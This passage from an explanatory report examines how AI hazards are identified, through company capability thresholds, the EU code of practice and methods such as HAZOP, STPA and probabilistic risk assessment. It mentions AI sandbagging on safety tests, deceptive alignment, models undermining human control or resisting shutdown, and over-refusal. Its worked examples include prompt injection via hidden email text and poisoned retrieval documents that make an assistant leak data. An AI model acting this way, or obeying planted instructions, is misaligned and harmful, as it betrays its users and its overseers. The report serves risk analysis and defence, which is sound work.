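Even where the companies agree on a danger, they measure it differently. For automated research, OpenAI's Critical threshold is either a superhuman research agent or several months of sustained progress in which each generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's upper level is a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold is either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling in the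 rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings a ninefold gain because developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If the two companies measured progress in the same way, Anthropic's doubling would come well before OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

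These entries also weaken the claim that developers can test for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses the model. Google DeepMind plans to judge its research thresholds partly by how much its own research has sped up, which requires employees to be using the model already. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed its thresholds.

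### What OpenAI's criteria leave out

A capability must meet five criteria before OpenAI will make it a Tracked Category. Readers can also use these criteria to work out what the list cannot contain.

| Criterion | A capability qualifies only if | What this tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm | Ways of failing that nobody has thought of |
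| Measurable | OpenAI can adopt or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Behaviour that appears only in real use, and subjects OpenAI may not study |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Most accidents at one hospital, school or company |
| Net new | People could not cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators using existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Familiar harms that AI makes somewhat more common |
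| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it | Gradual harms that society could still correct |

The hazard from the hospital's discharge notes fails the severity criterion, since an invented test result might kill only one patient. But if hospitals across a country used the tool for ten million notes a year, and one note in 5,000 contributed to a grave injury, 2,000 people would be injured each year, which is enough to count as severe. The hazard would probably still fail the last two criteria, because doctors were putting wrong results in notes long before 2021, and hospitals could notice the pattern and fix it. OpenAI might argue that the scale was new, but the criteria wouldn't require it to.

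The measurability criterion is different because it depends on the state of the science, so it can exclude a hazard that is extremely dangerous. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it moved both to the Research Categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse related requests and says it would consult the US government about stronger safeguards.

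The exclusions are less absolute than they seem, because the Research Categories include some propensities as well as capabilities. One is sandbagging, a model's tendency to underperform on safety tests. OpenAI has sketched a response to each category. For sandbagging, it would look for tests that overcome the behaviour, or else assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. But neither list includes a model's tendency to state falsehoods confidently, which was the one hazard the hospital and the tutoring app had in common.

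OpenAI does not claim that the list is complete. It set a high threshold for inclusion so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser ones elsewhere. Anthropic similarly leaves other harms to its usage policy and research on social effects. So these documents are closer to the top band of a risk matrix than to a hazard register, and they work reasonably well for that purpose.

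### How entries come and go

Persuasion has moved on and off these lists more visibly than any other capability. The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked it from December 2023 alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed it on 15 April 2025, explaining that persuasion did not fit the new criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

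Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. When a reporter asked what it was doing about the danger, the company pointed to new evaluations that included studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company may have listed manipulation partly because it could measure it. It still describes the research as nascent and the threshold as exploratory.

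On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The new list covers loss of control and brings back harmful manipulation, which is still absent from OpenAI's other current list, the Preparedness Framework. The new framework's definition of systemic risk extends to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. However, OpenAI has no graded tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release is often a better way to address it than testing before release.

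OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities because it had changed its definition of severe harm, and later added it back to meet a legal requirement. Neither reason had to do with how persuasive its models had become.

The other changes have more varied causes:

- In April 2025 OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three. It kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category because it saw a distinct and possibly irremediable danger there. It moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the Research Categories because it considered its accounts of how they would cause harm too immature.
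- Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The February 2025 version added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developer's.
- In April 2026 Google DeepMind added the lower tracked levels to catch harm that is significant without being severe. For misalignment, the trigger is a model stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company can no longer rule out its undermining human control.
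- Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had thresholds for weapons and for AI research. The 2026 versions add one for sabotage by AI systems. By then Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports on every future frontier model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5.

The companies make nearly all these decisions themselves. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version of the framework is better overall but still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An airline also writes its own hazard register, but a regulator can inspect it and ask why something is missing.

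### Identification under the European code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Roughly, these are risks specific to the models' most advanced capabilities that could have a significant effect across the EU market and spread at scale. Developers can choose to comply by following the code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the nine-month drafting of its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

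Measure 2.1 combines an open search with a fixed list. In the open search, the developer compiles the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on research, on what it knows about this model and similar ones, and on incidents and near misses. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which risks are systemic. The developer must always treat the four risks on the fixed list as systemic.

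Appendix 1 supplies the material for the analysis. Under the nature of a risk, the developer considers such things as how fast the harm would happen, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it grows with the model's capabilities or with the number of people the model reaches. The sources fall into three groups:

- Capabilities include carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, planning over long periods and automating AI research.
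- Propensities include hallucination, discriminatory bias, unreliability and a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals.
- Affordances and other features of the deployment include access to tools, the amount of human oversight, the number of users and how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

This search is wider than the companies' thresholds require. It explicitly includes hallucination and the number of users. The number of users matters for harms that are small in each case but very common.

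Suppose a developer applied the process to lonely people becoming dependent on a chat assistant. This dependence is a risk to public health. Its sources might be a propensity to flatter users, a memory that makes the assistant feel like a friend, and a very large number of users. The process works well up to this point, but the developer must then decide whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If older and weaker models also make people dependent, the developer could reasonably conclude that the risk is serious but not systemic, and leave it off the list.

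The four specified risks in Appendix 1 are not subject to that decision:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks cover attacks and accidents that a model makes easier or worse.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, for example across a large population or among people who make important decisions.

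All three companies track automated AI research, which counts as a capability that could be a source of other risks, not as a fifth specified risk. Under Measure 2.2, the developer then writes scenarios for the risks it has identified.

The main political dispute over the code concerned fundamental rights. The third draft, in March 2025, kept a short list of risks that every developer had to assess and moved others, including risks to fundamental rights, to an optional list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary, even though the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. The counterargument is that this definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A company can build a discriminatory hiring tool with a small, old model, and the Act's rules for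 high-risk systems already apply to such a tool.

Both sides can cite the Act's text. The final code is something of a compromise, because developers must now consider fundamental rights when they search for risks, but the fixed list includes no particular rights risk. How much the legislators gained depends on how strictly the Commission's AI Office checks developers' reasons for leaving a risk out.

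### Whether a capability is a hazard

McDermid and colleagues object that the capabilities on these lists are not hazards in the engineering sense, because they do not belong to a particular system in a particular setting. The ability to find security flaws, for example, is as useful to people defending a power company's network as to someone attacking it.

The objection holds for a bare list, in which "cybersecurity" would be as uninformative as "wind". But the companies attach more than a name to each entry. OpenAI, for example, requires a threat model for each Tracked Category, identifying how severe harm could come about. If a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, an attacker can use it, and the targets cannot repair their software in time, the combination is quite close to a hazard in ICAO's sense.

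The entry still lacks a probability. Larch Air could look at how often aircraft overran at similar airports, but OpenAI is preparing for harms that, in its words, "have never been realized". Capability thresholds let a developer act without a probability. ICAO's sample table is similar in that a catastrophic outcome is never acceptable. I think this approach is defensible for mass-casualty weapons, but less so for smaller harms, because a manager deciding about a moderate harm mostly needs to know its probability.

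Whether a high score on a capability test actually predicts harm is a further question, and an empirical one.

### Where deployment comes in

The current frameworks partly address Ziosi and colleagues' criticism that they give too little attention to the deployment context. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could be over the threshold in one organisation and under it in another. OpenAI reviews a model again if it significantly changes the deployment, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune the model. When Google DeepMind judges how much risk remains after safeguards, it considers whether a release is small and private or large and public.

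In most of these cases, however, the developer uses the context only to judge the size of a danger already on the list, not to find new ones. Suppose Larch Air connects its baggage assistant to the refund system, and the assistant starts paying out on invented claims. The model has crossed no threshold for weapons, hacking or automated research, so no one working from the capability lists would have reason to look at refunds. A supporter of the second view would answer that catching such problems is Larch Air's job, as it would be for any other software it bought. That seems right to me for refunds, provided Larch Air knows it has the job and the developer has told it how often the model accepts false claims.

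### Harms that build up slowly

A threshold works well for an ability that makes a catastrophe possible once a model has it, but poorly when the harm comes from a small effect on a very large number of people. If a chat assistant with 500 million regular users made one in a thousand seriously dependent on it, 500,000 people would be affected. A developer that studied 1,000 users before release would have about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of including no one affected, and if it found one such person, it would have trouble telling them from someone who was already unwell.

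A better test would not entirely solve this. The assistant has the same abilities with 500 users as with 500 million, so no level of ability separates the harmless case from the serious one. OpenAI makes a related argument in defending its approach to manipulation, saying that monitoring after release suits many such risks better than evaluating the model beforehand. That approach is reasonable, but it leaves the developer without an agreed point at which it has to act, whereas for a weapons capability OpenAI has written down in advance what would make it stop.

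A developer could instead set thresholds on reach, for example by committing to an independent study once ten million children use its model for homework. But the developer would then need to know who its users are and what they are doing, and starting from capabilities was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

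## Third view: derive hazards from structured scenarios

A workshop on Larch Air's baggage assistant could find the refund problem that the capability lists miss, but only if a participant thought of it. The Tarn Valley workshop also depended on a participant thinking of the uninspected runway.

People who take the third view want hazard identification to depend less on luck. They would have analysts follow a procedure that covers each part of a system and each way it could go wrong, and write down what could follow from every combination, even those that look harmless. Any answer that ends in harm becomes a risk scenario.

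Deriving hazards from structured scenarios is most useful for accidents in which nothing breaks. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) studied a system under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a baby could still die because a doctor misread an alert or trusted it too much. To find that hazard, an analyst has to consider the model and the doctor together. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that a structured method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

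Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have long used such methods, but Ziosi and colleagues find that their use in the most advanced AI is still comparatively limited.

### Guidewords

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a structured examination of a process or operation to find problems that could endanger people or equipment, or prevent efficient operation.

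The team divides the system into sections and writes down what the designers intended each section to do. In a chemical plant, this might be "the pump moves 50 litres of coolant a minute from the tank to the reactor". The team then combines each intention with a fixed set of guidewords, usually *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*, often with *early* and *late* added. "No flow" might mean the pump has failed, and "reverse flow" might mean chemicals are running back from the reactor into the tank. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and anything that still needs doing.

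The same procedure works on software. For example, an invented assistant handles email for Maya, a self-employed piano teacher. It reads her messages, drafts replies for her to approve and pays her bills. It can pay up to £200 without asking her, and every Sunday it sends her a summary of its payments. The design intention for payments is that when a supplier sends a bill that Maya owes, the assistant pays that supplier the full amount by the due date. Four of the guidewords might produce these deviations.

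| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The assistant does not pay the bill | The bill arrives as a photograph, which the assistant does not process | Maya's insurance lapses |
| As well as | The assistant pays the bill and also forwards Maya's bank statements to the sender | The email contains hidden text, which the assistant follows as an instruction | A stranger obtains her financial records |
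| Reverse | The assistant pays someone who owes Maya money | A parent replies to one of Maya's own invoices, and the assistant treats the quoted invoice as a bill | Maya pays for lessons that she taught |
| Other than | The assistant pays someone other than the supplier | A fraudster writes from the supplier's hijacked mailbox and gives new bank details | Maya loses the money and still owes the bill |

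Most people asked to brainstorm hazards for this assistant would mention fraud and missed bills, but fewer would think of Maya paying her own customers. "Reverse payment" sounds like nonsense at first, so a team without the guideword would probably never have considered it.

A full HAZOP is slow because the team repeats the exercise for every section. The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is a related method that is quicker. The team looks at all or a large part of the system, and a facilitator uses a prepared list of topics, such as timing, people, equipment failure and emergencies, to prompt questions beginning "what if" or "how could". The team might ask, "What if Maya is in hospital for a month and nobody answers the approval requests?" or "What if her teenage son uses her laptop?" A HAZOP of the payment step might not raise either question, because both are more about Maya's household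 than about a payment. But SWIFT relies more on the facilitator, and a team using it could easily miss the reversed payment.

### Losses, controls and feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by identifying what people could lose. Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed the theory behind it in the early 2000s, when software had made it harder to explain accidents as chains of broken parts and human errors. In her theory, safety depends on whether the people, organisations and machines in a system adequately control one another.

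The STPA handbook, by Leveson and John Thomas (2018), defines a hazard as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. Analysts define hazards within a boundary around what someone responsible can control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a firm repairing a roof, which can fence off that roof but not the neighbour's.

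ICAO would count slush on a runway as a hazard. In an STPA for Larch Air, the slush would be part of the environment, and the hazard would be something like "an aircraft touches down without enough runway to stop". Larch Air can prevent that landing by diverting the flight, although it cannot prevent snow.

An STPA has four steps. First, the analysts list losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Maya could lose money, privacy or the goodwill of people she deals with. One hazard is that money she does not owe leaves her account, and another is that a bill she owes becomes overdue. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the assistant must not send money that Maya does not owe".

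Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Maya controls the assistant by setting the £200 limit and approving larger payments. The assistant controls payments by sending instructions to the bank. The company that makes the assistant can change its settings and update its model. Feedback runs in the other direction, as when the bank confirms a payment or the assistant sends Maya her Sunday summary. The analysts also note the information each controller acts on, called its process model. The assistant's process model includes a list of unpaid bills and the suppliers' account numbers, while Maya's is her understanding of what the assistant does.

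The third step is to consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. Here they are for the instruction to pay, which the assistant can give once or on a repeating schedule.

| Unsafe form | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the instruction when the situation requires it | The assistant does not pay a £240 insurance bill, because Maya has not seen the approval request | A bill goes past its due date |
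| The controller gives an instruction that creates a hazard | The assistant pays a £180 bill into an account that does not belong to the supplier | Money that Maya does not owe leaves her account |
| The instruction comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant pays a builder's final bill before Maya has checked that the work is finished | Money that Maya does not yet owe leaves her account |
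| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant keeps paying for a rehearsal room after Maya has given it up | Money that Maya does not owe leaves her account |

In the last step, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe action. Here is one possible loss scenario for the £180 payment.

A fraudster takes over the mailbox of Maya's piano tuner and sends a bill for £180 with a new account number. The tuner visited last week and usually charges £180, so the bill matches what the assistant expects. The amount is under the limit, so the assistant does not ask Maya. The bank receives a valid instruction and pays. When the bank confirms the payment, the assistant marks the tuner as paid. The Sunday summary reads "Piano tuner, £180", which looks right to Maya. Ten days later the real tuner sends a reminder, and the assistant files it as a duplicate because its records show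 the bill as paid.

The limit, the bank, the summary and the duplicate filter all worked as their designers intended. The HAZOP had already identified the fraud under *other than*, but the loss scenario also shows why nobody notices it. An email alone can change a supplier's account number, the summary leaves out the change, and the filter hides the message that would have alerted Maya. Each gap suggests a requirement. For example, the assistant could refuse to use a new account number until Maya has phoned the supplier, and could show her any reminder about a bill it has already marked as paid.

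### Adding probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment adds estimates of likelihood to the scenarios. For a nuclear power station, engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and calculate the probability of each, partly from the known failure rates of equipment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for general-purpose AI systems. It cannot rely on failure rates in the same way, because nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts that fail independently at known rates.

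In aspect-oriented hazard analysis, assessors start with a taxonomy of the system's "aspects". It has four broad categories: capabilities, affordances, domain knowledge and impact domains. Affordances also include the system's inputs and configuration. Domain knowledge covers areas of expertise that could enable harm, such as biochemistry. Impact domains are the things that could be harmed, such as people's health, public institutions or ecosystems.

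Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards. The clusters and individual hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that suit the system they are assessing. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they aim to sample the possibilities broadly.

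Assessors can generate hazards from an aspect in several ways. In bottleneck analysis, they hold the rest of the system fixed and ask what harm would become possible if this aspect reached its highest plausible level. They also look separately at harms from competence, where the system succeeds at something people do not want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. More thorough assessments also consider pairs of aspects. Skill at logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system may each be manageable, but together they could let a system plan a sophisticated attack.

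The next task is to write a risk pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate this with a system that answers questions by looking things up in a store of documents:

| Element of the pathway | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its store |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker supplies a document with misleading data or hidden instructions |
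| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation | The system retrieves the corrupted information while answering a routine question, and takes an action nobody intended |
| Hazard close to the harm | The system forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Affected domain | People's privacy and security |

Assessors can work forward from the source or backward from the harm. They can also draw on a list of "propagation operators", which are general ways a risk spreads or grows. Suppose a diagnostic system is slightly biased against one group of patients. The harms can accumulate as doctors use it more, spread as other hospitals adopt similar models, and become harder to undo as medical practice adapts to the system. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk pathway can describe slow harms like these, although estimating their size is much harder.

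Each scenario then receives a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The likelihood bands are wide, from odds of between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 at the top to less than 1 in a trillion at the bottom. To choose a band, assessors break the scenario into steps. A simple version is:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

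Test results can inform a single step of a scenario. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, an assessor could use that as partial evidence for the step in which an attacker evades the safeguards. The assessor would first need to consider how closely the test resembled the real situation.

The uncertainty in the steps compounds. Suppose assessors put the three probabilities at 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. If each of the last two estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be from 1 in 40 to 1 in 400,000. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence supports. They also require assessors to record their assumptions, so that someone who disagrees can see which step to dispute.

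When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and record the highest estimate that remains after discussion. The report card then gives the highest risk level for each group of aspects. This guards against underestimating a risk, but a team that writes more scenarios will tend to report a higher maximum. Two models would therefore be hard to compare if one team had spent a day writing scenarios and the other a month.

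### How the methods have fared on AI

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that AI developers could borrow. They began with a leading international standard on risk assessment, added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and narrowed more than 100 candidates to ten. They excluded many methods designed to assess hardware reliability. Their final ten do not include HAZOP or SWIFT. They included STPA, but gave it the weakest of three grades of recommendation and classed it as a way to analyse risks already identified.

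Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies, scenario analysis and the fishbone method for identifying risks. In the fishbone method, a team starts from an unwanted event and keeps asking why it might happen, working through categories such as people, equipment and procedures. They suggest using it before testing a model that might try to avoid being shut down. The team could ask whether there are times when no one is watching the model, such as a change of shift, which is similar to the gap Larch Air found in its snow crew's rota. They say the fishbone method handles feedback loops badly and misses causes in any category the team leaves out, and that there is little evidence that the futures people describe in scenario analysis occur. They assessed the methods but did not test them.

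Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to real systems: the sepsis warning system, a program that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos. The lead author carried out each analysis. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15, drawing on developers and artists. The team drew nine control diagrams in all.

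The losses they identified for the image generators included loss of creativity, diversity and reputation, but no physical injuries. They could still use STPA to trace how such losses might come about. For example, a developer might set a safety filter so loosely that it admits harmful images, or so strictly that it blocks legitimate ones. One reason might be that the person responsible for safety requirements had no time to review the training data before the launch date, which testing the model would not reveal.

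Rismani and colleagues found that most of the method transferred well, with some adaptation. In the sepsis case, the warning system normally advises the doctor, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on every alert, the software in effect controls the doctor. Analysts therefore have to allow roles in the diagram to change. The cases also produced loss scenarios in which the model is updated, retrained or used more widely and the existing safeguards are no longer adequate. Engineers seldom meet this kind of scenario in systems with fixed abilities.

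The study shows that a trained analyst can use STPA on quite different AI systems. It is weaker evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods would, because nobody analysed the same systems with another method. The lead author checked the hazards she identified against published research and with experts. Those checks could confirm that a hazard was plausible, but were less suited to finding hazards the analysis had missed.

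The evidence for the probabilistic method is at an earlier stage. When Wisakanto and colleagues described its spreadsheet tool, it was still in initial user testing. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework and particularly liked working both forward and backward along a pathway. They also asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their estimates, which seems a sensible priority because the results depend heavily on judgement.

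### Scenarios in the European code

Once a developer has decided which systemic risks its model poses, Measure 2.2 of the European code of practice requires it to develop an appropriate number of scenarios for each risk, at an appropriate level of detail. The measure does not prescribe a method, so a developer could use STPA, the fishbone method or an ordinary discussion among experts.

For cyber offence, one scenario might describe a criminal group with modest skills that uses the model to break into a regional power company. It would list what the company's defenders might notice, how the damage would spread and which steps the group could not manage alone. Testers could then measure how much the model helps with those steps.

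A HAZOP team writes scenarios to discover hazards, whereas under Measure 2.2 of the code the developer writes them for risks it has already chosen. A developer that left emotional dependence on a chat assistant off its list would not have to write any scenarios about it. The developer could still use a structured method during the open search in Measure 2.1, where it would help most in finding new hazards.

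### Deviations without a design intention

A HAZOP team needs to know the designers' intention before it can look for departures from it. The intention was easy to identify for Maya's payments. For a public chat assistant, it might be "give the user a helpful answer", and it is hard to say what *reverse* or *part of* would mean without knowing what the user wanted. The developer could declare a narrower use, but the analysis would then rely on an operational design domain, as in the first view.

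A developer can avoid part of this problem by choosing intentions that hold in almost every use, such as "the model follows the instructions of the person it is working for". Applying *no* to this intention gives a model that refuses a reasonable request, *as well as* gives one that takes extra steps nobody wanted, and *other than* gives one that follows instructions planted in a document or web page. A team could find all of these real hazards of general-purpose models without knowing about Maya or the hospital.

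Harms that come from a model's competence are a more serious difficulty. If a model gives excellent help to someone who wants to attack a power company, it has done exactly what the user asked. The team would need a second intention, such as "the model does not help people cause serious harm", before any guideword could flag the problem. To write that intention in useful detail, the team would have to know which kinds of help are dangerous. Capability lists supply that information, so guidewords work better alongside the second view than as a replacement for it.

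### A control structure for each type of deployment

STPA suits Maya's assistant because the analysts know about the £200 limit and the Sunday summary, which a model developer would not. Rismani and colleagues met this problem with the image generators. They found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around the creation and publication of a particular output, such as a storyboard, where someone chooses the prompt, filters screen the images and someone decides whether to publish. They could analyse a general-purpose system only by selecting one of its uses.

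One reply is to analyse types of deployment. A developer cannot draw a control structure for every customer, but it could draw one each for a chat assistant without tools, an agent that can read email and make payments, and a coding agent that can change a company's software. The features of a deployment are easier to list than its possible uses. Four yes-or-no features, such as internet access, long-term memory, the power to spend money and human approval of each action, give only 16 combinations. The analysis for an agent that can make payments would include the question of who can change a payee's account number, which each customer could answer for its own product.

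That would help many customers, including Larch Air with its refunds. But the developer would be analysing a component before it knew the final design, which McDermid and colleagues found difficult even for an electric motor. Maya's loss scenario depended on the wording of a summary and the behaviour of a duplicate filter, and a generic diagram would probably include neither. The customer would still have to do its own analysis, but it would start with a much better list of questions.

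For a model whose weights anyone can download, a team that drew the diagram before release would see how few controls remained afterwards.

### More combinations than people can examine

Suppose Maya's full control structure has 12 control actions, each with four unsafe forms. The analysts then have 48 cases to consider, which is reasonable work for a small team. If a developer repeated the exercise for each of the 3,000 work tasks that Anthropic identified in its January 2026 report, it would have 144,000 cases. One person spending a minute on each would need 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and a minute is too short to think of a case like the piano tuner's reminder.

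Interactions make the problem worse, because a taxonomy with 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues do not ask assessors to go through every group of three or more. They advise collecting threats that people already know about or have imagined, so even the structured method relies on lists and brainstorming for the most complicated interactions.

Language models could do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, points out that STPA takes so much expert labour that engineers mainly use it for severe losses in fields such as aviation. It proposes partly automating a modified version under human oversight. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) focuses on unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, which a model can draft for engineers to correct. *The Competence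 Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites research on using language models for HAZOP.

A team that relies on such a tool has a new system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA of AI-assisted safety tools themselves. Its control structure includes the language model, the software that checks the model's output and the engineer on call. Taking the control actions through the four unsafe forms produced hazards such as these:

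- The tool never logs one of its calls to the language model, so nobody can reconstruct the analysis.
- The written rules that govern the model change between two runs.
- The tool emails a report while errors in it remain unresolved.
- Someone tampers with the description of the system and so steers the analysis.

The last of these could be particularly damaging, because a supplier with something to hide might write the description. The exercise also counts in favour of STPA, because people who build safety tools may not see the tools as a source of danger.

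Automation reduces the work of writing scenarios more than the work of judging them. A language model could fill in all 144,000 cases, but someone would still have to decide which of the plausible answers mattered. A developer could have the model rank them, but the ranking might repeat any oversights in the answers. It is probably most practical to have the model fill in the cases for a few types of deployment and have people who know the setting review those with severe consequences.

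### What the analysts have to supply

A guideword can prompt a team to ask who else might receive Maya's money, but the answers depend on what someone on the team already knows, such as that criminals hijack tradespeople's mailboxes or that parents often quote an invoice when they reply to it. Two careful teams could therefore use the same method on the same assistant and produce quite different tables.

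Supporters of these methods largely accept this. Rismani and colleagues say the analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may fixate on the examples in the taxonomy and overlook stranger possibilities.

The best reply from proponents of structured methods is that these methods make some omissions visible. A reviewer who finds the *reverse* row empty can ask why, whereas the record of a brainstorm doesn't show what nobody mentioned. Rismani and colleagues similarly argue that starting with a list of losses lets anyone whose concern is missing object before the analysis goes further. This is an advantage over an expert's unaided list, though it doesn't establish how many hazards the methods find in practice.

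The advantage extends only to what the analysts include in the diagram or the taxonomy. The piano tuner may also have an assistant that reads his email and sends his bills. If nobody adds that assistant to Maya's control structure, the team can complete all 48 cases without considering what might happen when the two assistants interact.

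## Fourth view: expect gaps and find hazards by testing and monitoring

Testing can show how the piano tuner's assistant affects Maya's, even if nobody thought of the tuner's assistant beforehand. Someone could connect the two, let them exchange bills and reminders for a month with pretend money, and read the logs. People who take the fourth view would put most of their effort into work like this and add what they find to the register.

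The main argument for this view is that a list of hazards made before release can include only what the safety team knows or can imagine. The team might spend months on the list, but hundreds of millions of users will try things it never considered, often within days.

The system may also keep changing. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss "open-ended" agents, which produce new behaviour indefinitely. They write the estimated risk of a future output A as R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t], where h(A) is the harm the output would do and M_t is what an observer has learned by time t. The observer accepts an output if its estimated risk is no higher than some limit ε. An output produced soon after the check may pass while a later, stranger one exceeds the limit, so an approval may not hold months later. Few current systems are fully open-ended, but Sheth and colleagues think agents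 with a lasting memory already have some of the same problem.

### Reports and flight data in aviation

Besides holding workshops, airlines add to their hazard registers from accident reports, voluntary reports and flight data.

The American voluntary system grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

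The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 as a way to pass on such warnings. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt.

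Flight data monitoring can find hazards that no pilot noticed. After each flight, software compares the aircraft's recorded speed, height and other measurements with set limits and flags anything outside them. Suppose an analyst at Larch Air sees in January that the 19:40 flight touches down 150 metres further along the runway than the afternoon flight. No landing broke a limit, and none felt unusual to the crew. The analyst asks the pilots and learns that floodlights on a new ski slope dazzle them just before touchdown. The slope opened in November, so the people at the September workshop could not have listed the lights.

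The software alone would have missed this because it flags only what someone has set a limit for. The analyst found it by comparing ordinary flights and then asking people who knew what a normal landing looked like. A model developer has plenty of data to compare, but the model's users often cannot tell a normal answer from a faulty one.

### Testing without a checklist

In open-ended red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave without a fixed list of things to look for. A developer recruits people with varied backgrounds, gives them access to the model and asks them to investigate anything odd. Staff then group the findings and turn the important ones into tests they can repeat on later models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also mentions bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities.

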